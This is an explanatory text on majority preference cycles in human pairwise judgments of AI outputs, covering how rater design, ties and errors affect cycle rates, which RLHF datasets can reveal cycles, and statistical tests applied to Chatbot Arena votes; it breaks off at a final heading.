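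Researchers can get much of the benefit of rankings by asking each rater to judge all three pairs. This also reveals raters whose own choices form a loop, so a study can count them separately. Each rater's three judgments are linked, so a bootstrap should resample raters instead of individual labels.

Psychologists use a related test for whether pairwise choices could come from a mixture of consistent rankings. According to *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, the choices among three options must satisfy

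$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \leq 1$$

for every way of naming the options. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied this test to individuals who had made 15 choices per pair. When the choices come from a group, passing it does not rule out a majority cycle. In the standard cyclic population, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. A cycle with three 70% majorities would give 1.1 and fail. Such a result would mean that some people were inconsistent or that different groups had judged the different pairs.

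### Uneven sampling, errors and ties

Extra labels help less when they go to only some of the pairs, and they can even raise the apparent cycle rate. In the population with three 70% majorities and no cycle, one label on every pair gives an apparent cycle rate of 21%. With 25 labels on A against B and 25 on B against C, but still one on A against C, the rate rises to 29%. The extra labels make the first two results reliable, so the single label on A against C decides whether a cycle appears.

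If different groups judge different pairs, even unlimited labels can produce a false cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank the options A, B, C and 40% rank them C, A, B. The majority agrees with the first group on every pair, so there is no cycle. But if only the first group judges A against B and B against C, and only the second judges A against C, the labels always show a cycle: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

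The order in which raters see the responses can have a similar effect. Suppose three responses are equally good, but raters choose whichever comes first 55% of the time. If A always comes first against B, B against C and C against A, the labels will show a cycle with 55% majorities, and collecting more labels will make the cycle look more certain. Randomising the order removes this bias.

Raters also make mistakes. If every label has the same 10% chance of being wrong, a 60% majority looks like 58%. Such mistakes don't reverse any majority, but detecting this one takes over 50% more labels. Mistakes can reverse a majority when they are more common on one side. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer A to B but choose A only 60% of the time, while the other 40% strongly prefer B and always choose it. A then receives 36% of the labels, although most people prefer it. In the simulated elections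 in *Minimax Is the Best Electoral System After All* (Darlington, 2016), adding random errors to voters' ratings often removed the Condorcet winner. Darlington suspects that careless or misinformed voters are the most common reason real elections lack a Condorcet winner, but offers no direct evidence.

The way a researcher handles ties can change the number of cycles found in the same labels. Suppose each pair has four labels, 70% of the population prefers the majority option in each pair, and the population has no cycles. If the researcher counts every triple with a tied pair as having no cycle, 4% of triples look cyclic. If the researcher drops those triples, 10% of the remaining ones look cyclic. If the researcher breaks ties with coin flips, 17% of all triples look cyclic.

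When raters can answer that two responses are equally good, a study also has to define a win. *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (2023) counts a win only if a preference for one option is more common than both the opposite preference and indifference. Under this rule, D66 would not have beaten GroenLinks in the Dutch survey described earlier, because more respondents had no preference than preferred either party. Forcing raters to choose avoids this problem, but those who see no difference may then answer at random, which pushes the apparent cycle rate towards 25%.

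## Cycles when several people rank the same AI outputs

A majority cycle can appear in a dataset only if several raters have judged every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt. Most RLHF data don't meet this condition. In the few qualifying datasets that researchers have checked, 6% to 15% of prompts have a cycle, but those figures come from panels of only five people.

In typical RLHF data, only one person labels each comparison, because a second labeler would double the cost, according to *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Some public datasets also have just two responses per prompt. For InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, OpenAI asked labelers to rank four to nine responses. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise labels, but labels from one person's ranking can't form a cycle. If different people label different pairs,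 cycles can appear, but each label in them reflects one person's preference rather than a majority's.

Xiao and colleagues argue that having one label per pair helps explain why RLHF works. They prove that when every pair has exactly one label, the Bradley–Terry scores rank the responses by how many comparisons each one won, so a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score. But the response that wins all its comparisons in the collected labels may not be the population's Condorcet winner. In the earlier example, which had three 70% majorities and no cycle, a different person judged each pair. The Condorcet winner wins both its comparisons only 49% of the time, one of the other two responses wins both of its comparisons 30% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 21% of the time.

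### Which datasets could show a cycle

In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people judged each of more than 40,000 pairs of responses. Every prompt has only two responses, so the data can show how large a majority is but can't contain a cycle, which requires at least three responses.

In PRISM, participants saw up to four responses to their opening prompt and rated each on a scale from 1 to 100, as Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues explain in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. These ratings give a ranking, but only the person who wrote the prompt rated the responses, so we can't calculate a majority preference.

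The Community Alignment dataset, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten annotators saw four responses each, but they were asked only to choose the best one. Each choice settles three of the six pairs, since the chosen response beats the other three, but doesn't show how the annotator would order those three. If we count only the settled comparisons, the majorities always follow the number of first choices and can't form a cycle. The data can still show that some prompts have a Condorcet winner, because a response that more than half of the annotators chose must beat every other, but they can't show that a prompt lacks one.

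Two datasets do record complete rankings from several people. The first, HPSv2, contains human preferences between AI-generated images. Its training data have one annotator per pair, but ten annotators ranked nine images for each of the 400 prompts in its test set, according to *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026). The second comes from a survey about how AI models should behave, in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each one, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). A later release, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), keeps 986 prompts with an average of about 17 participants each.

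| Dataset | Responses per prompt | Raters per prompt | Can a majority cycle appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2 | 3 to 5 | No, there is only one pair |
| PRISM | Up to 4 | 1 | No, there is only one rater |
| Community Alignment | 4 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | No, raters give only a first choice |
| HPSv2, test set | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| CoVal | 4 | About 17 | Yes |
| TASTE | 4 | 5 | Yes |

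For 107 prompts, *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked three Malaysian participants whether each of three responses was acceptable, rather than which they preferred. As with the survey question about children's qualities, these answers can't produce a cycle, because the majority between any two responses favors the one that more people accept. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. When people find several responses acceptable, a forced choice between them may reflect only a slight preference, and a cycle among them may not matter much.

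### Cycles that disappear before anyone counts them

Published data may not preserve the disagreement among people who ranked the same responses. In *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), volunteers ranked two or more replies to the same message. The project merged their rankings using a variant of Tideman's method and released each reply's position in the merged order. The standard method accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would complete a cycle. The merged ranking therefore never contains a cycle, even if the volunteers' majority preferences did. People also wrote most of the replies, so even the original rankings would provide little evidence about AI outputs.

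Data cleaning can have a similar effect. The procedure in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that curates preference data for reward models, looks for cycles in the labels and corrects or gives less weight to labels that contradict a trusted reward model. Because that model gives each output a single score, it can't reproduce a cycle, so the procedure can break up real cycles as well as those caused by mistakes.

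Wang and colleagues filter disagreement more directly. They keep the three labels that agree most closely and drop a comparison if even those three are far apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. That may be useful for training, but it removes comparisons on which people hold opposing views. In a dataset with three responses per prompt, this filtering would probably reduce the number of cycles.

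### Five designers and four images

Zhu and colleagues measured majority cycles in people's judgments of AI-generated graphic design. They randomly divided ten professional designers into two panels of five, and both panels judged posters, logos, presentations and similar designs. One panel's prompts described the design's style, while the other's described its layout and contents.

Four image generators (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite) each produced one image per prompt. The designers saw two images at a time, without knowing which model had made them, and chose the one they preferred. The style panel judged images on five criteria and the description panel on four. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts, for a total of 720.

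Zhu and colleagues ranked the images for each designer and prompt by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to that designer's choices alone. This step forces every designer to be consistent, so it could hide loops in individual choices. They report no such loops in the released data, which would mean that all 3,600 sets of choices were consistent. This is surprising because reversing any of the three pairs that are not adjacent in a ranking of four images creates a loop. If designers had reversed just 1% of their choices at random, about 100 of the 3,600 sets should contain one. One possible explanation is that designers did not always make all six comparisons. The paper says they made six per prompt, but also that they continued until their ranking was settled.

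With five rankings and no ties, every pair of images has a majority winner. The table shows how many prompts had a cycle among the four images, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| Panel | Criterion | Prompts with a cycle (of 80) | Cycle rate (%) | Significantly below chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Overall preference | 12 | 15.0 | No |
| Style | Mood and tone | 10 | 12.5 | No |
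| Style | Visual hierarchy | 7 | 8.8 | Yes |
| Style | Colour harmony | 11 | 13.8 | No |
| Style | Typography | 6 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Description | Overall preference | 12 | 15.0 | No |
| Description | Colour accuracy | 9 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Description | Spatial accuracy | 12 | 15.0 | No |
| Description | Typography | 5 | 6.3 | Yes |

If the designers had ranked the images at random, 21.1% of prompts would have a cycle, or about 17 in every 80. All nine rates are lower, but five do not differ significantly from chance. With only 80 prompts, the test often misses a real difference. If the true rate for a criterion were 15%, the test would detect the difference only about a fifth of the time.

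The result is clearer when the nine criteria are combined. The designers' rankings produced 84 cycles in 720 prompts (11.7%), whereas random rankings would produce about 152. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The differences between criteria are much less certain. Cycle counts ranged from 5 to 12, about what we would expect if every criterion had the same true rate of 11.7%. At that rate, about half of the nine tests should come out significant, and four did. The counts are therefore not good evidence that designers judge typography (5 or 6 cycles) more consistently than spatial accuracy (12 cycles).

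The cycle rates also don't closely follow how much the designers agreed. Zhu and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Agreement averaged 0.18 for spatial accuracy and 0.12 for the style panel's typography criterion, yet spatial accuracy had twice as many cycles.

Agreement was modest throughout, with $\tau$ averaging about 0.15 across all nine criteria. Two designers therefore put a pair of images in the same order about 58% of the time. On average, 74% of the panel sided with the majority on a pair. The paper compares this with 62.5% for random rankings, but that figure is the probability that five random raters split three to two. Their average majority would be about 69%, so the designers were closer to chance than the 62.5% figure makes them appear.

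### Comparing the designers with voters

The 11.7% rate is the share of prompts with a cycle, while the 0.06% rate in the election surveys is the share of triples that were cyclic, so the two are not directly comparable. Four images contain four triples, and with no ties, a prompt with a cycle has one or two cyclic triples. The 84 prompts with cycles therefore contain between 84 and 168 cyclic triples out of 2,880, or between 2.9% and 5.8%. Random rankings would make 6.9% of triples cyclic.

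Much of the remaining gap may come from panel size. The election surveys had about 1,700 respondents each. The 1996 American survey as a whole had no cycle, but in Regenwetter and colleagues' samples of five people from it, the cycle rate was about 3%, close to the lower end of the range for the designers. The TASTE results are therefore only weak evidence that preferences about AI images are more cyclic than preferences about politicians.

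A cycle also doesn't always prevent the panel from choosing a best image. When five people rank four options at random, about a third of the profiles with a cycle still have a Condorcet winner. If the same fraction held for the designers' rankings, about 8% of prompts would have no Condorcet winner.

### Sushi, films and other images

For comparison with the designers' results, Zhu and colleagues calculated cycle rates for three existing datasets, always using panels of five and sets of four options. The sushi data contain rankings of ten kinds of sushi by about 5,000 people. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers drew ten panels and paired each with 40 random sets of four kinds of sushi, for 20,000 samples in total.

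The film samples came from MovieLens, a collection of ratings from one to five stars. The films were chosen from the 100 most frequently rated, and each panel consisted of people who had rated enough of the same ones. This gave 24,000 samples. The HPSv2 samples used the same four image generators for every prompt and 50 panels of five drawn from the ten annotators. With 400 prompts, this gave 20,000 samples.

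| Data | Average agreement ($\tau$) | Samples with a cycle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 images | 0.30 | 6.0 |
| Sushi | 0.14 | 10.7 |
| TASTE, all criteria | 0.15 | 11.7 |
| Films | 0.22 | 14.6 |
| Random rankings | 0 | 21.1 |

The large numbers of samples make these rates look more precise than they are. All 20,000 HPSv2 samples come from the same 400 prompts and ten annotators, and two panels of five drawn at random from ten people share 2.5 members on average. Drawing more samples would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from using only these annotators and prompts.

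The cycle rate also depends on which options people rank. Zhu and colleagues used only the four best generators in HPSv2, because the next best had a much lower average rank. Including the weaker ones would probably have lowered the cycle rate, since nearly everyone would put their images last. The rate was 6.0% for HPSv2 and 11.7% for TASTE, which could mean that people agree more about photographic images than about graphic design, or that the four generators in HPSv2 differed more in quality than the options in TASTE.

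Films are the odd case, with more agreement than sushi but also more cycles. The star ratings may be part of the reason. A person who rates four films on a five-point scale will often give two of them the same rating, and the researchers needed a strict order. Breaking these ties at random would add cycles, while breaking them the same way for everyone would create false agreement.

### Do low cycle rates rule out factions?

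Zhu and colleagues argue that if the designers belonged to factions with conflicting tastes, cycles would be more common than under random rankings. Because the cycle rates were low, at most 21.1% for any criterion, they conclude that the designers share a weak common order, with some individual noise. They therefore recommend training one reward model for everyone instead of several for different groups.

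Two factions of designers can't produce an excess of cycles if everyone within a faction ranks the images in the same order. In a panel of five, one faction must have more members. It wins every pair on which the factions disagree, and everyone agrees about the rest. The panel's majorities therefore match the larger faction's ranking, so there is no cycle, however much the factions disagree.

Adding some noise doesn't change the conclusion. Suppose half of a population ranks three options at random, a quarter ranks them A, B, C, and a quarter ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, so this population has no common order. Yet the two opposed factions make cycles rarer: 4.3% of five-person panels will have one, compared with 6.9% if everyone ranked the options at random.

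Producing an excess of cycles takes at least three factions. Of the 20 ways to choose three different rankings of three options, only two can produce a cycle in a panel with an odd number of members: the standard set (ABC, BCA and CAB) and its reverse. The other 18 always give value-restricted profiles. When the population is split equally among the three rankings in the standard set, 37% of five-person panels have a cycle. A low cycle rate is therefore not evidence against factions, though a high rate can be evidence for them.

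Even factions that produce cycles can go unnoticed in an average across prompts. In a hypothetical population, everyone belongs to a faction and nobody makes random errors. On 80% of prompts, 70% of people rank the four images in one order and the other 30% rank them in the reverse order. On the remaining 20% of prompts, people split equally among the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. The table compares the results expected from random panels of five people from this population with the actual results from the designers' panels.

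| Measure | Imaginary factions | TASTE, all criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a cycle | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Average share of the panel in the majority | 75% | 74% |
| Average agreement ($\tau$) | 0.16 | 0.15 |

This population is contrived, and differences in agreement between prompts would probably distinguish it from the real designers. But all three averages fit a population made up entirely of factions about as well as they fit one with a weak common order.

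A more direct test is whether the same designers take the same side on prompt after prompt. TASTE is well suited to this because each panel judged hundreds of prompts. Zhu and colleagues compared every pair of designers and found one in each panel who stood apart. In the style panel, the pair that disagreed most included this designer on every one of the five criteria. In the description panel, the most divided pair included the equivalent designer on three of the four criteria. The researchers treat these two people as unreliable or unusual raters, but either could also represent a minority taste. If one designer always ranked the images in the opposite order to the other four, average agreement would be 0.2, which is within the range they found, and no cycle would ever occur.

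Ten designers are also too few to rule out factions in the profession. If 10% of designers shared a distinctive taste, 59% of five-person panels would include none of them. All ten participants came from one online platform, which could make some tastes even less likely to appear.

The cycle rates are equally weak evidence about whether majority cycles exist among designers in general. If Zhu and colleagues are right about a weak common order, all 84 cycles are apparent cycles, because the majorities in the wider population would follow that order. But a low cycle rate doesn't prove that the population has no cycle. Fewer than 4% of five-person panels drawn from the 49/49/2 population show a cycle, although the population itself has one. The rate is higher, at 20%, for the 60/20/20 population from earlier sections, which has no cycle.

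### Does a model that compares images directly do better?

Zhu and colleagues also trained small models to predict the designers' choices. Most of these models gave each image a score, and the best of them predicted 58.3% of the choices. Another model took both images as input and predicted which would win, so it could represent a cycle. It predicted 61.1% of the choices.

The improvement doesn't show that the model learned any cycles. Comparing two images directly may make some differences easier to notice, such as when only one has legible text, and the researchers had this kind of advantage in mind. The improvement came from pairs that divided the panel. On unanimous pairs, accuracy fell from 67.7% to 65.3%. A useful next step would be to compare the two models separately on prompts with and without a cycle. If the advantage came from cycles, it should be concentrated on the 84 prompts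 that have one.

### Rankings that researchers could still check

TASTE appears to be the only study to report majority cycle rates per prompt for people's judgments of AI outputs. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, includes a test for cyclic triples, but the rates it reports are for AI judges. Those cycles are inconsistencies within one rater rather than majority cycles.

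CoVal is the most promising source for another count. Its panels are about three times as large as those in TASTE. To make the responses differ in viewpoint, researchers had a model describe different opinions about the ideal answer and then write responses that reflected them. The prompts cover subjects such as universal basic income and discrimination in hiring. People are more likely to disagree about these responses because of their values than because one is badly written, so CoVal is a good place to look for cycles that reflect more than carelessness.

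A count of cycles would need a clear rule for ties. If each of 16 people is equally likely to prefer either of two responses, the panel will tie about 20% of the time. Participants could also rank two responses equally. With odd-sized panels and no equal rankings, random rankings of four responses would produce a cycle on 21% to 26% of prompts, depending on panel size.

Hitzig and colleagues instead average the positions that people gave each response and sort the responses by that average. This always produces an order, apart from ties, so it can't reveal a cycle. In the standard three-voter cycle, every option has an average position of two, so the result looks like indifference.

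Their follow-up study recruited 982 people, each of whom ranked three responses to up to 20 of 140 prompts, so its panels may have been much larger, averaging up to about 140 rankings per prompt. The earlier calculations showed that establishing a cycle with three two-thirds majorities takes about 82 labels per pair, so panels this large could be enough to confirm the strongest possible cycles but too small to detect most others. However, the responses are less suitable because they probably differ less in viewpoint than the original four. One was the crowd's favourite from the first study, and the other two were rewrites of it.

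Voting theorists have started to analyse data of this kind. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for deciding which options a group should accept, using data from political elections, moral dilemmas and ethical evaluations of AI. One method adapts the Smith set, the smallest set of options that each beat every option outside it. If there are no ties, the standard Smith set has one member when there is a Condorcet winner and at least three when there isn't. Reporting its size for each prompt would therefore show how often there is no Condorcet winner.

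Rankings from the Habermas Machine could also be checked for majority cycles. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes this Google DeepMind system, which drafts statements intended to express common ground among a small group. Group members rank several drafts, criticise the winner and then rank a set of revised drafts. The system can combine rankings with the Schulze method, which picks a winner even when there is a cycle, so participants may not see that one occurred.

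Each statement is meant for the group that ranked it, so a cycle in the group's rankings would reflect a real disagreement about what the group should say, not sampling error. The data are public and cover both rounds, so researchers could check whether cycles become rarer after people have read and criticised a shared statement. Fewer cycles would be consistent with the finding from deliberative polls that discussion makes preferences fit a common line more closely. They could also mean that the revised drafts differ more clearly in quality, since the two rounds use different statements.

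## Testing a whole network of comparisons, with Chatbot Arena as the example

Confirming a single majority cycle takes many labels on each of three pairs, and few datasets have that many. But some have thousands of comparisons spread over dozens of options, which researchers can test together. The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, a public website where people send a prompt to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer, so the options are models rather than responses to one prompt. Analyses have found that one score per model doesn't quite fit the votes, but this doesn't show that the votes contain a majority cycle.

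### Counting circular triples

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a test based on the number of circular triples, meaning triples whose three results form a loop. The count requires only the number of rivals that each option beats. In a triple without a loop, one option beats the other two, while in a circular triple no option does. An option with $w$ wins beats both of the others in $w(w-1)/2$ triples. If there are $K$ options and no ties, the number of circular triples is therefore

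$$\frac{K(K-1)(K-2)}{6} - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}.$$

In the earlier example with four responses, A, B and C form a cycle and D beats all three. A, B and C have one win each, which makes no pairs of wins, and D has three wins, which make three pairs. The sum is therefore 3, and subtracting it from the four triples leaves one circular triple.

If one person made all the comparisons, the count measures that person's inconsistency. If each result is the majority of several people's labels, it measures apparent majority cycles.

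A test based on the number of circular triples is weak because a 51% majority affects the count as much as a 99% majority does. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, simulated 30 items with ten comparisons of each pair and built in two loops that shared a pair. The test detected the loops in only 8% of simulations, barely above the 5% expected from false alarms. Thirty items contain 4,060 triples. If the items are evenly matched, chance alone makes about 1,015 of these circular, give or take about 28, so one or two more would not stand out.

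### Splitting preferences into scores and a cyclic component

More sensitive methods use the size of each majority, usually in log odds. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the votes for an option divided by the votes against it, so an even split gives 0 and a 73% majority gives about 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds for a pair equal the difference between the two options' scores, so the log odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that, in a connected network of comparisons, one score per option can reproduce all the log odds if and only if they sum to zero around every loop.

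When a loop sum isn't zero, we can split the log odds into the differences between the best-fitting scores and a remainder, called the cyclic component, which no set of scores can reproduce. With three options and equal numbers of comparisons, the cyclic component on each pair is a third of the loop sum.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with log odds of 1. Each majority is then 73%, and the majorities rank the options A, B, C, so there is no cycle. But the loop sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, where the last term is negative because the loop goes from C back to A. The least-squares scores are 2/3 for A, 0 for B and −2/3 for C.

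| Pair | Log odds | Difference in scores | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A over C | 1 | 4/3 | −1/3 |

The Bradley–Terry model can't fit these majorities, because it would add the two log odds of 1 and predict log odds of 2, an 88% majority, for A over C. But the preferences are transitive, and even satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, since the majority for A over C is as large as the other two. With these scores, the majorities would form a cycle only if the cyclic component were more than 4/3, four times its actual size. Preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive, as Singh and Davidov point out in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024).

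A larger cyclic component doesn't necessarily mean there is a cycle, either. The table compares this example with three populations from earlier sections. The cyclic share is the cyclic component's share of the sum of squared log odds.

| Population | A over B (%) | B over C (%) | C over A (%) | Loop sum | Cyclic share (%) | Majority cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds of 1 | 73 | 73 | 27 | 1.0 | 11 | No |
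| 60/20/20 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 2.4 | 47 | No |
| 49/49/2 | 51 | 98 | 51 | 4.0 | 35 | Yes |
| Standard cyclic | 67 | 67 | 67 | 2.1 | 100 | Yes |

The 60/20/20 population has no cycle, but it has a larger loop sum than the standard cyclic population and a larger cyclic share than the 49/49/2 population.

Even without a cycle, a cyclic component can make the Bradley–Terry model rank the wrong option first. In one version of an example from Xing, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C, so A is the Condorcet winner. If people compare every pair equally often, the model ranks the options by their average share of the vote. B averages 64% and A averages 60%, so the model ranks B first.

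The scores also depend on which other options are in the network. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) shows this for Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. In the paper's example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. If the network contains ten copies of B, the ratings imply that A beats C only 63% of the time. This matters for AI leaderboards, which often list several versions of the same model.

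### Singh and Davidov's test

Singh and Davidov's test adds up the evidence of a cyclic component from every pair. They designed it for comparisons that record how much one item beat another by, such as the difference in points between two basketball teams. The test statistic is

$$R = \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\left(\bar{Y}_{ij} - (\hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_j)\right)^2,$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between items $i$ and $j$, $\bar{Y}_{ij}$ is their average result, and $\hat\mu_i$ and $\hat\mu_j$ are the fitted scores. If there is no cyclic component, $R$ comes only from random variation. Its average is then the variance of a single comparison multiplied by the number of compared pairs minus the number of items plus one. A much larger value is evidence of a cyclic component. In the simulation with 30 items, this test detected the two loops 82% of the time, compared with 8% for the count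 of circular triples.

With three items and $n$ comparisons of each pair, $R$ is $n/3$ times the square of the loop sum, so the test checks whether the loop sum is further from zero than chance would explain.

Running the same check on votes takes much less data than confirming a cycle. If a population has a cycle with three 60% majorities, about 66 votes per pair give an 80% chance of rejecting the Bradley–Terry model, while confirming the cycle takes about 240. But the check can also reject the model when there is no cycle. In the example with three 73% majorities and no cycle, about 120 votes per pair give the same chance of rejection. Singh and Davidov sketch a version of their test for votes, but they consider it unsatisfactory because it doesn't fully account for results that can only be a win or a loss.

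The test can't detect anything if the comparisons contain no closed loop. Suppose people compared A with B and B with C, but never A with C. Whatever the results, some set of scores will fit them perfectly, so $R$ is zero. The same is true if people compare each of ten models only with the same reference model, however many votes they cast.

Uneven data can also hide a cyclic component. In another of Singh and Davidov's simulations, most pairs had only a few comparisons, while the pairs in the loop had at least 20. When the sum included every pair, the test detected the loop 11% of the time. Limiting the sum to pairs with at least ten comparisons raised this to 68%, because the excluded pairs had added only random variation.

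As the number of items grows, a few loops become harder to find. Let $K$ be the number of items and $\psi^2$ the average squared cyclic component over all pairs. The random variation in the average squared gap shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, so $\psi^2$ must be at least of that order to be detected. Singh and Davidov prove that, in the limit, the test is certain to detect loops if $K\psi^2$ grows without bound and fails if $K\psi^2$ tends to zero. If each loop's strength is bounded, the number of loops must therefore grow at least as fast as the number of items for the test to detect them.

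Suppose every pair is compared ten times, and each loop has a cyclic component as large as the standard deviation of a single comparison. By their formula, an 80% chance of detection then requires two or three separate loops among 30 items, and about 25 among 300.

With only one comparison per pair, the test can't separate a cyclic component from random variation unless the researcher knows how large the random variation is or has a list of suspect items in advance. In simulations where the researcher had the right list of six suspect items and half the pairs had one comparison each, the test detected four loops between 42% and 55% of the time. Singh and Davidov acknowledge that researchers rarely have such a list.

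A significant result also doesn't establish its cause. Singh and Davidov applied the test to nine seasons of American professional basketball and, in every season, rejected the model that gives each team a single score. But a team involved in loops one season had only a 51% chance of being involved in loops the next, compared with 39% for other teams. Teams also improve and decline during a season, and Singh and Davidov note in their other paper that when scores change over time, a fixed set of scores can fit badly without any true cyclic structure.

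### A small misfit in Chatbot Arena

Xing applied the split to 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which were 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected network had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, about 200 per pair. Fitting scores to 32 models uses 31 of the 74 degrees of freedom in the log odds, leaving 43 independent loop sums.

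The cyclic share was 4.2%, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. Sampling error alone would make this share greater than zero, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes in which the Bradley–Terry model was exactly right. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations, and fewer than 1 in 100 reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave nearly the same p-value (0.007).

No individual triangle of models stood out. The most extreme loop sum was about three standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable among so many triangles. The evidence for a cyclic component comes only from the network as a whole.

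The result also depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, as Chatbot Arena's own scoring does, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06. It disappeared when Xing also included pairs with fewer votes. Ties pull every result towards an even split, which could hide a real cyclic component, but they also reflect voters' judgments that two answers are about equally good.

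Xing's simulations assume that votes are independent, which they may not be, since one person can vote many times. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.71 times as much variation in a much larger set of Chatbot Arena votes as independent votes would produce. If repeat voting caused all the extra variation, and if the factor were the same in Xing's data, correcting for it would reduce Xing's likelihood-ratio statistic from 70.6 to about 41, close to the 43 expected by chance with 43 independent loops. But some of the extra variation could come from a cyclic component, so this correction may be too large.

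The misfit is small even at face value. After a rough correction for sampling error, Xing estimates that the best-fitting scores lose 0.0013 bits of information per vote. This corresponds to a typical cyclic component of about 0.09 in log odds, or about two percentage points on an evenly matched pair.

### Contests between related models

Bakshi and colleagues found a more specific pattern in 1.8 million votes on 129 models. Before looking at any votes, they sorted pairs of models by how closely related the models were. The pairs included versions of the same model, different sizes of one generation, and models from the same company but different generations. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes, they had 2,650 pairs and 1.14 million votes.

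Votes between related models were more decisive than the scores predict. Bakshi and colleagues measured this with a multiplier, $k$, on the difference between the two models' scores:

$$\text{log odds of } i \text{ over } j = k_{ij}(s_i - s_j).$$

Unrelated models have a multiplier of 1, which gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

| Relationship | Multiplier | 95% interval | Multiplier with ties as half wins |
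|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.19 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.10 |
| Same company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.06 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% majority into 76%. For example, the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. The difference, about 0.19 in log odds, is an average loop sum for triangles that contain both Llama models, so it is direct evidence of a cyclic component.

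A likely explanation is that voters notice differences more easily when two models differ in only a few respects, while votes between unrelated models, which differ in many ways, depend more on taste. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, how similarly two models worded their answers predicted the effect so well that knowing their relationship added almost nothing. In the 2024 data, the relationship still mattered after accounting for wording. Versions of one model also tied more often (44%) than unrelated models (35%). Xing suggested that voters' limited attention might explain the cyclic component. Bakshi and colleagues point out that this would make comparisons between hard-to-distinguish models look less decisive, which is the opposite of what they found.

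These multipliers can't create a majority cycle. Multiplying a difference in scores by a positive number changes the size of the majority, but the model with the higher score still wins each contest. The votes can therefore depart from the Bradley–Terry model in this way, with overwhelming statistical significance, and still give a consistent order.

The corrected scores also barely change the leaderboard. The average model moved by 2.2 Elo points and none moved by more than 8, which would change the expected win rate in an evenly matched pair by about one percentage point. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, where the ordinary scores fit well.

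### Reported cycles and Condorcet winners

Gharat and colleagues examined tables of win rates from seven sets of human votes on AI models, five of them from Chatbot Arena. Every set had a Condorcet winner, and four of the seven contained at least one cycle. In the votes on tasks involving images, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat all three. In an early set of chatbot votes, GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner, and the cycle was among three much weaker models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy.

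By Kendall and Babington Smith's formula, only one or two of the 56 triples in Gharat and colleagues' table for eight text-to-image models are circular, including the cycle described earlier. The exact number depends on which model won each of the three contests whose win rates round to 50%.

As in the election surveys, the cycles were among models that lost to a Condorcet winner. Gharat and colleagues did not test any of the cycles for sampling error, so all are apparent cycles. They also left models without public prices out of four of the sets. A different choice of models could have added or removed cycles, or changed which model beat all the others.

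### What a vote between two models measures

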